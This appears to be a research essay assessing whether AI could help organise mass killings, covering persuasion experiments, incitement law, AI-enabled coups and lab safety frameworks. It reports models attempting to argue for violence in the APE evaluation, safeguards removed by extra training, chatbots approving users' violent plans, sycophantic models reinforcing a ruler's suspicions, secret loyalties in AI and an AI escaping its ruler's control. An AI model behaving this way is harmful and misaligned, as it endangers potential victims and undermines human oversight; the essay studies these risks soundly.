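Five attackers could do terrible harm, and a chatbot twice as convincing would produce ten, but either number is far below the roughly 200,000 perpetrators in Rwanda.

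Now suppose the government supports the attacks. People no longer fear the police, and may fear what will happen if they refuse. If one convinced person in ten took part instead of one in a thousand, and nobody stopped them, the same chatbot would produce 1,000 attackers. In this example, a better chatbot could increase the number of convinced people at most tenfold, because it can't convince more people than it talks to. A change in the political situation could increase the share who act by much more. How well a chatbot persuades people, which the experiments measure, may therefore matter less than political conditions that they can't measure.

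The chain also assumes that people change their minds before they act, which the petition experiments give reason to doubt. Suppose instead that 2,000 of the 100,000 people who talk to the chatbot already favour violence, and that the chatbot gets 1 per cent of them to decide to take part. Then 20 people would decide to take part, and 10 of them would have the opportunity, without the chatbot having changed anybody's beliefs.

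The chain also doesn't count people who follow others. In Granovetter's model of a riot, one additional rioter can lead a hundred people to join, so a chatbot might have the most effect if it found a few instigators. But the calculation would overestimate the chatbot's effect if the people who liked its arguments would have joined anyway.

### Will models argue for violence?

An organiser also needs a model that does what it is told. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested this with the Attempt to Persuade Eval, usually shortened to APE. It measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds, and no real person is on the receiving end:

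1. One AI model receives an instruction to persuade a user of a particular statement.
2. A second model plays the user, who starts out rejecting the statement.
3. A third model judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. Another model checks for refusals.

Of the 600 topics, 100 were plainly harmful, covering physical violence, mass murder, torture, human trafficking and the sexual assault of minors. The models behaved very differently on these.

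| Model | Response to the plainly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet | Nearly always refused on issues such as violence, trafficking and torture |
| GPT-4.1 | Refused on trafficking, but attempted persuasion on more than 15% of topics in some other categories, including physical violence |
| Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attempted persuasion in about 30% of cases |
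| GPT-4o | Attempted persuasion in about 60% of cases |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Attempted persuasion across most of the harmful categories |

In a separate breakdown, GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 83 per cent of the topics about physical violence and 48 per cent of those about mass murder. After the researchers removed its safeguards with additional training, the figures rose to 100 and 93 per cent. The ordinary GPT-4o refused every direct request for help with the same harmful acts. Its safeguards apparently detected requests for help with a crime more reliably than instructions to persuade someone else to commit one, although the companies' policies forbid both.

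The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. GPT-4o's overall rate varied from 56 to 74 per cent depending on which models played the user and the judge. On the harmful topics, the judge agreed with human reviewers 77 per cent of the time. Because the user was simulated, the test can't show whether an attempt would have persuaded a real person. It also counts all attempts to argue for murder equally, regardless of how well they are argued.

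Newer models have replaced most of those in the table. When Costello and colleagues used the same kind of judge in their conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the conspiracy theory as instructed in 97 per cent of conversations, Grok 4 in 94 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro in 88 per cent. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21 per cent, and more often argued against the theory. These figures are not firm evidence about violence, since a model may promote a conspiracy theory about the moon landing and still refuse to promote murder. But they show that a highly capable model can largely resist such instructions, and that newer models did not automatically have good safeguards.

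### Attackers and hateful images

In a few cases, chatbots have responded approvingly to people who were considering violence. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika chatbot, which replied that it was impressed when he said he was an assassin. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 accepted that he had become psychotic, but found that his homicidal thoughts had begun before that. The chatbot may have encouraged him, but nobody can tell whether he would have gone to the castle without it.

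In a lawsuit filed in Texas in December 2024, a family alleged that when their teenage son complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot on Character.AI told him it could understand why some children kill their parents.

Neither company set out to recruit attackers. The cases suggest that a chatbot can make a dangerous person feel supported just by agreeing with him. But they are evidence about individuals in distress, and a mass killing would need a great many people to act together.

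People also use AI to make propaganda. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* examined 1,326 AI-generated anti-Muslim images and videos posted by 297 social media accounts between May 2023 and May 2025. Some showed Muslims as snakes, and others made violence look harmless or funny by drawing it in the style of a popular cartoon studio. Of 187 posts reported to the platforms, only one, on X, had been removed by the time of writing.

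The posts received 27.3 million "engagements", but about 24 million of these were views on X, and a view may mean only that the post appeared on someone's screen. The researchers chose the accounts because they regularly posted hateful material, so the figures do not measure how common such images are in India. The study also does not show that any of the images led to an attack.

The same problem arises in Britain, where people used AI-made images to stir up unrest after a teenager killed three girls in Southport in 2024, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate. False claims about the attacker's identity were also spreading, so it would be hard to tell how much the images added. AI made them cheaper and quicker to produce, but hateful pictures were already plentiful. AI's ability to hold a personal conversation with every reader is newer.

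### Cheap conversation and limited attention

AI's low cost is the strongest reason for concern. The canvassers in the donation experiment earned £140 an hour, while a model can hold thousands of conversations at once for very little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange messages with the public. An organiser would no longer need recruiters who speak every local language or are comfortable with what they ask people to do. Software that pays people or gives them orders would be a further step, because it would not have to convince them of anything.

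Some people may also trust a chatbot more than a party official. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether towards a conspiracy theory or away from it, although frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Participants rated the chatbot more highly when it argued for the theory they half believed than when it argued against it, and their trust in AI rose slightly after it had misled them.

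The main reason for doubt is that few people will spend ten minutes discussing politics with an unfamiliar chatbot unless somebody pays them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that for mass persuasion, how many people see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is. Platforms can also block automated accounts. Labelling a message as AI-written does not seem to make it less persuasive, but an AI's reputation for taking sides might, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

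In most of these experiments, participants heard only one side of the argument. In ordinary life people also hear from relatives, clergy, journalists and rival parties, some of whom could use chatbots too. The conspiracy experiments show that AI can talk people out of false beliefs as well as into them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) apply this to theories about events that are still developing, when a rumour is most likely to set off violence, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*.

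Reducing belief in a conspiracy theory differs from deradicalising an extremist, though, and a committed extremist might never start the conversation. Competition between messages also depends on who controls the country. A government that wanted a massacre could block chatbots that argued against the killing and promote its own chatbots.

### Influence on a leader

An AI might do more harm by persuading one ruler than by persuading a crowd. A ruler already has the army and the officials that a mass killing needs, so most of the chain no longer applies. For example, a few conversations with the seven or so men who set China's grain levies could have affected millions of people.

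The experiments provide little evidence about such people. An average over thousands of paid volunteers doesn't predict how one president will respond. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. A ruler also hears from ministers, generals and spies, who each have reasons to discredit a rival source of advice.

But the AI could simply reinforce what a ruler already believes. Straus found that leaders become more willing to use mass violence as they feel more threatened, and many leaders in a war already suspect some group of helping the enemy. A model that tended to agree with its user could strengthen that suspicion without anyone having planned it. A selection of true reports about a minority's disloyalty could do the same. An AI might also influence a ruler for purposes of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic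 Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists persuasion among the abilities that could make an AI agent dangerous if it pursued goals its makers had not intended.

AI advice could also prevent a disaster. Unlike Mao's officials, a model has no job or family to lose, so it could report that people were starving when no official dared to. But a ruler like Mao probably wouldn't keep using such a model, since he could replace it even more easily than he replaced his defence minister.

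## Could AI organise the people, or make them unnecessary?

An organiser can pay people to take part in mass killing, or give them jobs without telling them what the jobs are for, so he doesn't have to persuade them that violence is right. AI could help to assemble the large numbers of people that mass killing has needed. It could also do their work, so a ruler with enough machines might not need people at all, and it would no longer matter whether they were willing.

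### Strangers who commit crimes for money

Much of the evidence on hiring strangers online comes from Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe. European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that Moscow has since outsourced many operations to people it finds through social media and messaging apps, though Moscow denies this.

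In March 2024, three people burned down a warehouse in east London that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. British investigators found that the three did not know they were working for Russia. Dylan Earl, who received their video of the fire, was in contact with Wagner, a Russian paramilitary organisation.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a list of such cases. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, from vandalism to bombings and assassination plots, and identifies 172 perpetrators. About 95 per cent had no formal connection with Russian intelligence. Only 26 clearly supported the Kremlin, and nearly all of those also took money. Euractiv's *How money drives Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) likewise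 concludes that recruits take part for money rather than ideology.

Some people will accept money to do much worse than arson. Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026) describes criminals who use social media to hire people, many of them very young, for attacks that include murder. In its first year, a European police task force identified more than 1,400 people linked to this trade.

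Human handlers seem to have done most of this recruiting, so these cases show what an organiser can achieve before AI makes the work cheaper. The results are mixed. In OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'*, the Estonian security expert Indrek Kannik calls the mass recruitment of saboteurs "trash fishing", because few attempts succeed but each costs very little. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* reports that the authorities in Poland stopped many arson attempts before anyone lit a fire.

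Russia may have reached a similar conclusion about its amateur recruits. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026) summarises a report by Poland's internal security agency. The agency says that in 2023 Russian services relied mainly on one-time agents they had recruited online. Over the next two years they put more effort into organised cells, drew on criminal gangs, and preferred former soldiers and police officers. They also trained more of their agents in Russia. Russia would have had less reason to spend money on these changes if untrained strangers had been good enough for serious attacks.

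### An AI that hires people

An AI agent is a system that can carry out a task in several steps with little supervision, for example by searching websites, sending messages and making payments. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that such an agent could commit physical crimes without a robot by hiring people through ordinary freelance websites. It would need only an account and a means of payment.

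A website called RentAHuman already lets AI agents advertise jobs for people. The jobs Krook found there include taking a photograph, tasting a food product, attending a meeting, and bringing a cold Pepsi to an agent's user outside a club in Barcelona. Some users have called the site a scam. The site shows that an AI can advertise a job and hire someone to do it, but nothing on it resembles managing a criminal organisation.

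Krook mainly asks who would be guilty. Someone who unknowingly helps with a crime is usually an "innocent agent" in law, and the blame falls on the person who used him. But an AI has no legal personality and can't have a guilty mind. Its user may have asked for something lawful, and its developer may have been unable to predict what it would do. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, and suggests closing it partly by holding users and hired workers strictly liable, without proof of intent, if they ignore commonly known risks.

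This gap matters less in deliberate mass killing, because someone who tells an AI to arrange murders plainly intends them. That person could still be hard to find. Krook considers one case in which the user is anonymous, and another in which a team of AI agents divides up the work and each agent hires people separately.

Hired workers can stay innocent only while they can't see the harm. The London arsonists did not know whom they were working for, but they knew they were burning a building. A man can't attack his neighbours with a machete without knowing it, so concealment would have done little for Rwanda's organisers. The purpose of loading grain is easier to hide, but the people who loaded it in the Soviet Union answered to a government that already controlled the land, and no one could have gained that control by hiring workers through a freelance website.

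### Staff work

Mass killing has also needed administrators, such as Rwanda's local officials and the Khmer Rouge's party committees. AI could do some of their work, including keeping records, planning deliveries and passing on instructions.

The most careful recent assessment of this possibility concerns armed groups, not civilians. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) study civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct war between great powers. They ask whether AI could help armed groups work together, or help a state direct groups that fight on its behalf. Such groups struggle to find compatible partners, check that those partners are genuine and communicate without exposing themselves. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied forces through training, weapons and money. Kempkey and colleagues think AI might shorten that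 process by automating routine communication and planning.

They treat the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as a product:

expected harm = rate of attempts × rate of success × severity

In the near term, they think AI-enabled coordination is unlikely to raise any of the three, because rivalry, ideology and mistrust would still keep groups apart and AI can't yet replace long relationships. In the longer term, they call an increase in each of the three a "realistic possibility", which on the British intelligence scale they use means a probability of roughly 40 to 50 per cent. That probability covers an increase of any size. They have low confidence in these judgements because nobody has yet seen AI enable a kind of cooperation between armed groups that wasn't possible before.

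Governments might gain more from AI than rebels would. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that a fragile state in a long conflict may turn to AI because it is short of capable people for intelligence, coordination and decision-making. More governments might then acquire the kind of reach Rwanda's government had in 1994. But better records don't make people obey, and Rogall found that in Rwanda armed men had to turn up in person.

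Good administration can also save lives. If officials had reported harvests faster and more honestly, China's government could have cut the grain levy in time. Whether AI would do more good or harm in this kind of work depends on what the people in charge want to know.

### From scattered attacks to sustained killing

ICCT's list averages about three incidents a month across Europe. Rwanda had roughly 200,000 perpetrators, more than a thousand times the 172 on the list. The list is certainly incomplete, since Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, most by people the police never identified. But even if the true number of perpetrators were ten times higher, it would be less than one per cent of Rwanda's.

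This comparison is somewhat unfair. Russia has not been trying to kill large numbers of Europeans, so we can't learn from its campaign how many people would accept money to do so. The campaign still shows how hard it is to run violent operations in countries with working police forces, even for an organiser with a state's money and experienced intelligence officers.

AI could help most with the "trash fishing" that Kannik describes, because it could hold enough conversations to make a low success rate tolerable. If one conversation in a thousand leads to a completed attack, a handler who manages a thousand conversations a year gets one attack, and a system that manages a million gets a thousand.

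The success rate would probably fall, though. In a million conversations, many people would tell the police, and some of the recruits would be undercover officers. Platforms would look for the pattern, and payments would leave records. About 90 per cent of the people on ICCT's list acted with at least one other person, so one arrest can lead to others. After the first murders, new recruits would learn from the news what the work really was. A campaign of arson can survive such losses because no fire depends on the others, but the perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide needed somebody to keep the police away throughout.

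A government willing to protect killers usually has officials and soldiers who can find recruits without AI. The organisers who would gain most from automated recruitment are therefore those without state support, and the police can stop them. The main exceptions are places where the state has collapsed. Armed groups there already recruit and pay fighters openly, and AI might make them better organised.

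### A ruler who needs fewer people

Automation could be more dangerous if it removed the need for recruits. The research group AI Impacts sets out the reasoning in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a summary that names genocide as an example:

1. Until now, large projects have needed the labour of many people.
2. This holds back projects that most people would refuse to work on, and holds back even more those that people would try to stop.
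3. Projects to cause great destruction, such as genocide, are of both kinds.
4. AI will let large projects go ahead with the cooperation of very few people.
5. AI will therefore make such projects easier, and one of them more likely to succeed.

The idea is older than today's AI models. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016) pointed out that rulers have to pay the police and militias who keep them in power. If rulers could automate repression with armed machines linked to surveillance, they would have a strong incentive to do so, because they wouldn't have to give the machines a share of the country's wealth.

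Amodei makes the argument for much more capable systems. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. AI could also read a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would be needed, so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He thinks democracies are at risk too, because many of their safeguards depend on soldiers and officials refusing to turn on their own population.

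*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar at the research organisation Forethought, applies the same reasoning to seizures of power. People who overthrow a government have always needed soldiers to join them and officials to cooperate. AI that could do the work of both would weaken that check. The report describes three main dangers: that AI systems will be loyal to a single leader, that somebody will build secret loyalties into them, and that a few people will have access to far stronger AI than anyone else.

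A coup need not involve mass killing. But the historical cases did not refute the small-group version of the chokepoint argument largely because a small group has no army or administration. If a few people could use AI to seize a government and then run it, they would no longer face that obstacle. Forethought has in mind heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, who are few but already very powerful. Amodei notes that even AI companies, including his own, lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. A cult or a terrorist cell is much further from having either.

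### How much protection does refusal give?

AI Impacts acknowledges that its argument does not show how large the effect is. It could be small, since the governments in the historical cases found enough people to carry out their policies once they had committed to them.

But those cases leave out any plans that leaders dropped because they expected their generals to refuse. The prospect of refusal could therefore be a strong check on starting a mass killing, even if refusal seldom stops one that has started. Nobody knows how often leaders have dropped plans for this reason, so nobody can say how much danger removing that check would add.

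Automation removes only one of the two obstacles in step 2 of the argument. Machines could replace people who won't take part, but other people would still try to stop the project. The Rwandan Patriotic Front and Vietnam ended mass killings from outside, and drones would not have protected the killers unless the drones could also win a war. Amodei accepts that countries with equally powerful AI might hold one another in check, but replies that each government could still repress its own population, which would have no such AI to defend itself.

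Surveillance also flags innocent people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that these false alarms create grievances and swamp the security services. As an invented example, suppose 50,000 people in a country of 50 million are plotting against the government. A system detects 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 49,500 plotters and 499,500 others, so about nine in ten of the people it flags are innocent.

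This would trouble a ruler who wanted to arrest only real opponents, but it might not restrain one who was ready to kill on suspicion. The Khmer Rouge's forced confessions must have produced many false accusations, and the party acted on them anyway. A government that makes errors on that scale can weaken itself by killing its own officials, but in Cambodia this happened too late to save most of the victims.

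Rulers would also have to trust the machines. In a reply to the Forethought report, one reader argues that somebody who used AI to seize power would make it easy for the AI to take power itself, since he couldn't readily use people to control it at the same time. A cautious ruler might keep human soldiers for this reason. But a reckless ruler might rely on AI anyway, and an AI that escaped his control would not necessarily treat the population any better.

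Full automation is also some way off. Kempkey and colleagues report that by 2025 Ukrainian units were using software that let one operator choose a target while several drones coordinated the strike. They know of no operational use of swarms that select and attack targets without any human input. For now, such systems reduce the number of people who have to agree, but still need some. Drones also need technicians and factory workers, who can refuse, but they work far from the victims and may never learn how their work was used.

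### People who approve what a machine suggests

A human check can weaken even when people keep their posts. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. One of them said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, though the army had found that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

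The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to check independently that an attack on each target would comply with international law and the military's own rules.

If the officers' account is right, a person formally made each decision but had little time to disagree with the software. This is evidence about how people delegate judgement, not about mobilisation, because Israel already had a large army under orders and the software neither recruited nor replaced its soldiers.

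### Factories, batteries and chips

In 1994, most Rwandan homes had machetes, and the people who used them needed no factory. A ruler who replaced people with drones would face the material bottleneck that was missing in Rwanda, because drones need motors, batteries, chips and electricity, and the ruler would have to keep replacing what broke.

The amounts could be enormous. Ukraine has built one of the world's largest drone industries under the pressure of war, and its defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, three times as many as in 2024. Compare that with Amodei's image of drones that follow every citizen, using deliberately simple assumptions:

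1. The country has 50 million people, and one drone has to be in the air for each of them at all times.
2. A drone flies for half an hour and then recharges for an hour, so each person requires three drones.
3. The country therefore needs 150 million drones, or 33 years of purchases at Ukraine's planned rate for 2025, even if none ever breaks.

A ruler would not need to follow everyone. Phones and cameras already track people more cheaply, and a few thousand drones might frighten a city into obedience. Amodei also expects powerful AI to speed up manufacturing. Even so, the calculation suggests that replacing all of a ruler's soldiers and informers would take a large industry, which outsiders would almost certainly notice.

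This bottleneck differs from the one for nuclear weapons because drone parts are also used in toys, cameras and power tools, whereas hardly anyone has a legitimate use for highly enriched uranium. China, whose factories dominate the market for small drones, introduced export controls on some drones and components in 2023, but both sides in Ukraine have continued to use Chinese parts.

Small numbers of drones are even harder to control. According to figures cited by Kempkey and colleagues, drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and to 260 in the first half of 2023. Guarding the supply might therefore stop a private group from assembling millions of drones, but not from buying a few dozen. It would also do little against a large state that makes its own.

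Advanced chips are a narrower bottleneck. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and wants democracies to stop selling them to China's government. Withholding them might limit who can develop the strongest systems, or run them on the scale he fears. It would have less effect on a government that already has large data centres on its territory, which Amodei warns it could seize.

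Nor would it affect an organiser whose software needs no advanced chips. The small model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to be persuasive could run on a laptop, and a model that sends messages to recruits or keeps records might not need much more computing power. The material bottleneck for an AI organiser could therefore be slight, though there is still little evidence that AI can organise anything on this scale. A drone army would replace human killers far more directly, but it would depend on an industrial supply chain that only a state or a very large organisation could maintain.

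## What can be guarded when there is no material to control?

An organiser who recruits people with an AI model on his laptop needs no shipment that customs officers could intercept. Others can still try to restrain him by limiting what AI models will do, stopping armed groups, silencing calls for violence or protecting food supplies. Governments and aid agencies have tried most of these measures for decades. AI companies are newer to the problem, and they disagree about whether to test a model's power to persuade as a danger.

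### What AI companies and the EU look for

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own priorities, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the law. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are similar documents. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a separate framework for legal compliance. The European Union (EU) also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the chairs who drafted its safety chapter describe on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act.

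| Document | Does it cover persuasion or manipulation? | Danger level that triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No, though the 2023 version did | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Yes | None yet |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Yes | One, which the company calls exploratory |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | No | None |
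| Anthropic, compliance framework, December 2025 | Yes | A system of tiers |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Yes | Each company sets its own |

In December 2023 OpenAI listed persuasion among four risks it would track, but dropped it in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that, to be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion by other means, including restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse.

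Mass mobilisation would probably struggle to meet the novelty requirement, because governments organised massacres long before AI. A much cheaper or larger version might still count as new. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, objects to OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion. It also calls defending only against moves that somebody can describe in detail "doomed", though this criticism is mainly about autonomous AI.

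OpenAI began covering persuasion again in May 2026 because of the law. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, companies following the EU code must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI added harmful manipulation to its legal framework and defined it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", giving influence operations and election interference as examples. It has not set danger levels for this risk, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

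OpenAI has not restored persuasion to its main framework. It promised in August to revise that framework, but the reasons it gave were cybersecurity, monitoring and containment (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

Google DeepMind treats a model as dangerous if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow, compared with a world without generative AI. The company does not recommend very costly protection against theft of such a model, because it expects the harm to come more slowly and thinks society can defend itself. That is reasonable for an election campaign in a country with a free press, but Rwanda's organisers killed most of their victims in about six weeks, and a government that controls the media can disable many of society's defences.

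Anthropic's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic wants to reserve the policy containing these thresholds for the worst dangers, such as threats to humanity's existence or to the stability of global systems, and handles other dangers elsewhere. A model meets the threshold for known weapons if it would significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical training. This test is close to the small-group version of the chokepoint argument.

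### Would the tests notice?

Google DeepMind (2026) describes a way to test manipulation on people. Researchers record each participant's attitude and randomly assign that person to one of three conditions: material without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer people, or a model without that instruction. They then measure attitudes again, along with what participants do. Measuring behaviour matters because, in the petition experiments, a model's effect on opinions barely predicted how many signatures it obtained.

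Even so, the test could easily miss a contribution to mass violence. RTLM seems to have worked mainly through militiamen and local leaders, and such people are unlikely to volunteer for a study. If 5 people in a sample of 1,000 already want to attack somebody, and a chatbot persuades all 5 to do it, the share who have decided to attack rises by half a percentage point, which researchers could mistake for chance.

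Testers could check more easily whether a model *agrees* to argue for killing. Kowal and colleagues did this with simulated users and found large differences between models, so a company can learn that its safeguards are weak before anyone misuses the model. Monitoring after release is still useful because it shows what real users try. But a company can monitor only the models it runs, and an organiser can run a small persuasive model himself.

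None of the frameworks has a danger level for helping to organise large numbers of people. OpenAI's legal definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths from a single incident, but a famine does not fit easily into that definition. A model that helped a ministry plan grain collections would appear to be doing ordinary office work. The EU code does direct companies to look for other risks to public safety and fundamental rights, so a company could add mass mobilisation to its own list of risks.

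Google DeepMind may also judge a release acceptable partly because other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. Small, freely available models are already so persuasive that, for persuasion, this reasoning could excuse almost any release. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds the framework improved but criticises its reliance on the company's internal judgement.

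For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders could not use them to cause a catastrophe. The controls should bind everyone up to the chief executive. This may be the most relevant protection against a ruler with an automated army, although the recommendation doesn't mention persuasion. Anthropic presents it as a goal for the whole industry and says it can't promise to meet it alone.

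### How accurate are early warnings?

Early-warning models rank countries by the risk that a mass killing will begin there, using facts such as population, recent conflict and type of government. When the Early Warning Project tested its method on past years, about two in three countries where a mass killing later began had been in its top 30. New mass killings begin in roughly two countries a year, so the top 30 would include one or two of them. Fewer than one in twenty listed countries would have a new mass killing in any one year.

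Goldsmith, Butcher and colleagues (2013), in *Forecasting the onset of genocide and politicide*, reported higher accuracy for a somewhat different kind of event. Their model flagged 91 per cent of the cases in which a genocide or political mass killing began, and cleared 79 per cent of the country-years in which none did. Across about 160 countries, that is still more than 30 false alarms a year.

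Such lists are accurate enough to help governments decide where to send diplomats and analysts, but they can't justify an invasion. Even a specific warning may not lead to action. In January 1994 an informer told Dallaire's UN force in Rwanda about hidden weapons and orders to register Tutsi in Kigali. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. Dallaire wanted to seize the weapons, but UN headquarters refused.

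### Troops, sanctions and relief

Two weeks after the genocide began, the UN Security Council voted to cut Dallaire's force to about 270 people. It imposed an arms embargo on 17 May, when most of the Tutsi victims were already dead.

Dallaire believed that about 5,000 well-equipped soldiers could have stopped much of the killing. Kuperman (2000) disagreed in *Rwanda in Retrospect*, estimating that even a large American intervention would have saved only about 125,000 Tutsi, roughly a quarter of those who died. His estimate assumes that Washington could not have recognised the genocide for about the first two weeks, and that troops would then have taken weeks to arrive. Soldiers already in the country would not have faced that delay. If Rogall is right that visiting armed men drew in most of the civilian killers, blocking a few main roads early might also have saved people far beyond the roadblocks.

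Studies of many conflicts suggest that troops can protect civilians. In *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013) studied African civil wars and found fewer civilian killings where the UN had more soldiers and police. Their model predicts 106 civilian deaths a month without UN troops and fewer than 2 with 8,000. The UN doesn't place troops at random, but it tends to send them to difficult wars, which should make them look less effective than they are. However, 106 deaths a month is far below Rwanda's rate, so we can't infer from this result what peacekeepers could do once a government has committed itself to genocide.

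The troops' aim also matters. *International Intervention and the Severity of Genocides and Politicides* (Krain, 2005) found that interventions reduced the killing when they opposed the perpetrators or helped the victims, but not when they were neutral. *The effect of economic sanctions on the severity of genocides or politicides* (Krain, 2017) found no reduction in killings already under way. Sanctions might do more if threatened before the killing starts, since Straus found that leaders who depend on exports have a reason to hold back.

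Troops can also protect food. An American-led force landed in Somalia in December 1992 to stop armed groups from looting aid during a famine. The Refugee Policy Group, a research organisation in Washington, later estimated that relief had saved about 100,000 lives, but only about 10,000 of them after the troops arrived. By then the worst of the famine had passed.

Relief can also do harm. Nunn and Qian (2014), in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, concluded that American food aid made civil conflict more common, perhaps because fighters steal it. Other economists have argued that this result reflects unrelated trends rather than an effect of aid. The possibility of theft is a reason to guard convoys rather than to withhold food from starving people.

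### Radio stations and platforms

Jamming RTLM might have reduced participation by about a tenth. Radio can also draw fighters away. In *The Reach of Radio* (2020), Armand, Atwell and Gomes studied messages urging members of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, to go home. Using a method like Yanagizawa-Drott's, they found that areas with more of these messages had more defections and fewer deaths. This is unusually good evidence that persuasion can reduce killing by an armed group.

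A 2017 German law threatened large social media platforms with fines if they failed to remove illegal hateful posts. Jiménez-Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that anti-refugee crimes fell by 1 per cent for each standard deviation of far-right social media use. The effect was small, and attitudes to refugees did not change. The law seems to have worked by making it harder for attackers to coordinate, which suggests that moderation can prevent some violence even when it does not change attitudes.

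Shutting down the whole internet is much riskier. Gohdes (2015) found in *Pulling the plug* that Syria's government killed more people during network disruptions. The government may have cut communications to help its own offensives, so the study doesn't prove that the disruptions caused the deaths. But a shutdown can't protect people from the government that orders it.

### The media trial

The UN set up an international tribunal for Rwanda in November 1994. In what became known as the media trial, it tried two founders of RTLM, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, together with Hassan Ngeze, who edited the anti-Tutsi newspaper *Kangura*. In 2003 the judges convicted all three of crimes including direct and public incitement to commit genocide.

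Incitement is "public" if it addresses people at large, for example through a broadcast. It is "direct" if it calls for genocide rather than merely hinting at it or encouraging hatred. Coded language can qualify if the audience understands it as a call to kill. The speaker must also intend genocide. The crime is complete once the speaker has made the call, even if nobody acts on it, so prosecutors did not have to show how many people RTLM had persuaded.

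Appeal judges narrowed the verdict in 2007, holding that hate speech is not in itself incitement to genocide. They were satisfied that RTLM had directly called for genocide after 6 April 1994, but not that its earlier broadcasts, which had stirred up hatred, had done so. Nahimana remained guilty because he could have stopped the station's staff and did not. The judges overturned Barayagwiza's conviction for RTLM's incitement because prosecutors had not proved that he still controlled the staff after 6 April. They upheld Ngeze's incitement conviction for articles he published in 1994. All three men still received prison sentences of at least 30 years.

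The trial came far too late to stop the broadcasts. Any protection it offers comes from deterring others, which is hard to measure. Governments and companies can at least use the law to identify fairly precisely which speech they have the strongest case for blocking.

### Who is guilty when a machine incites?

A person who tells an AI model to write calls for genocide and then broadcasts them can be guilty just as if he had written them himself. Guilt is harder to assign if the model produces the calls without such an instruction.

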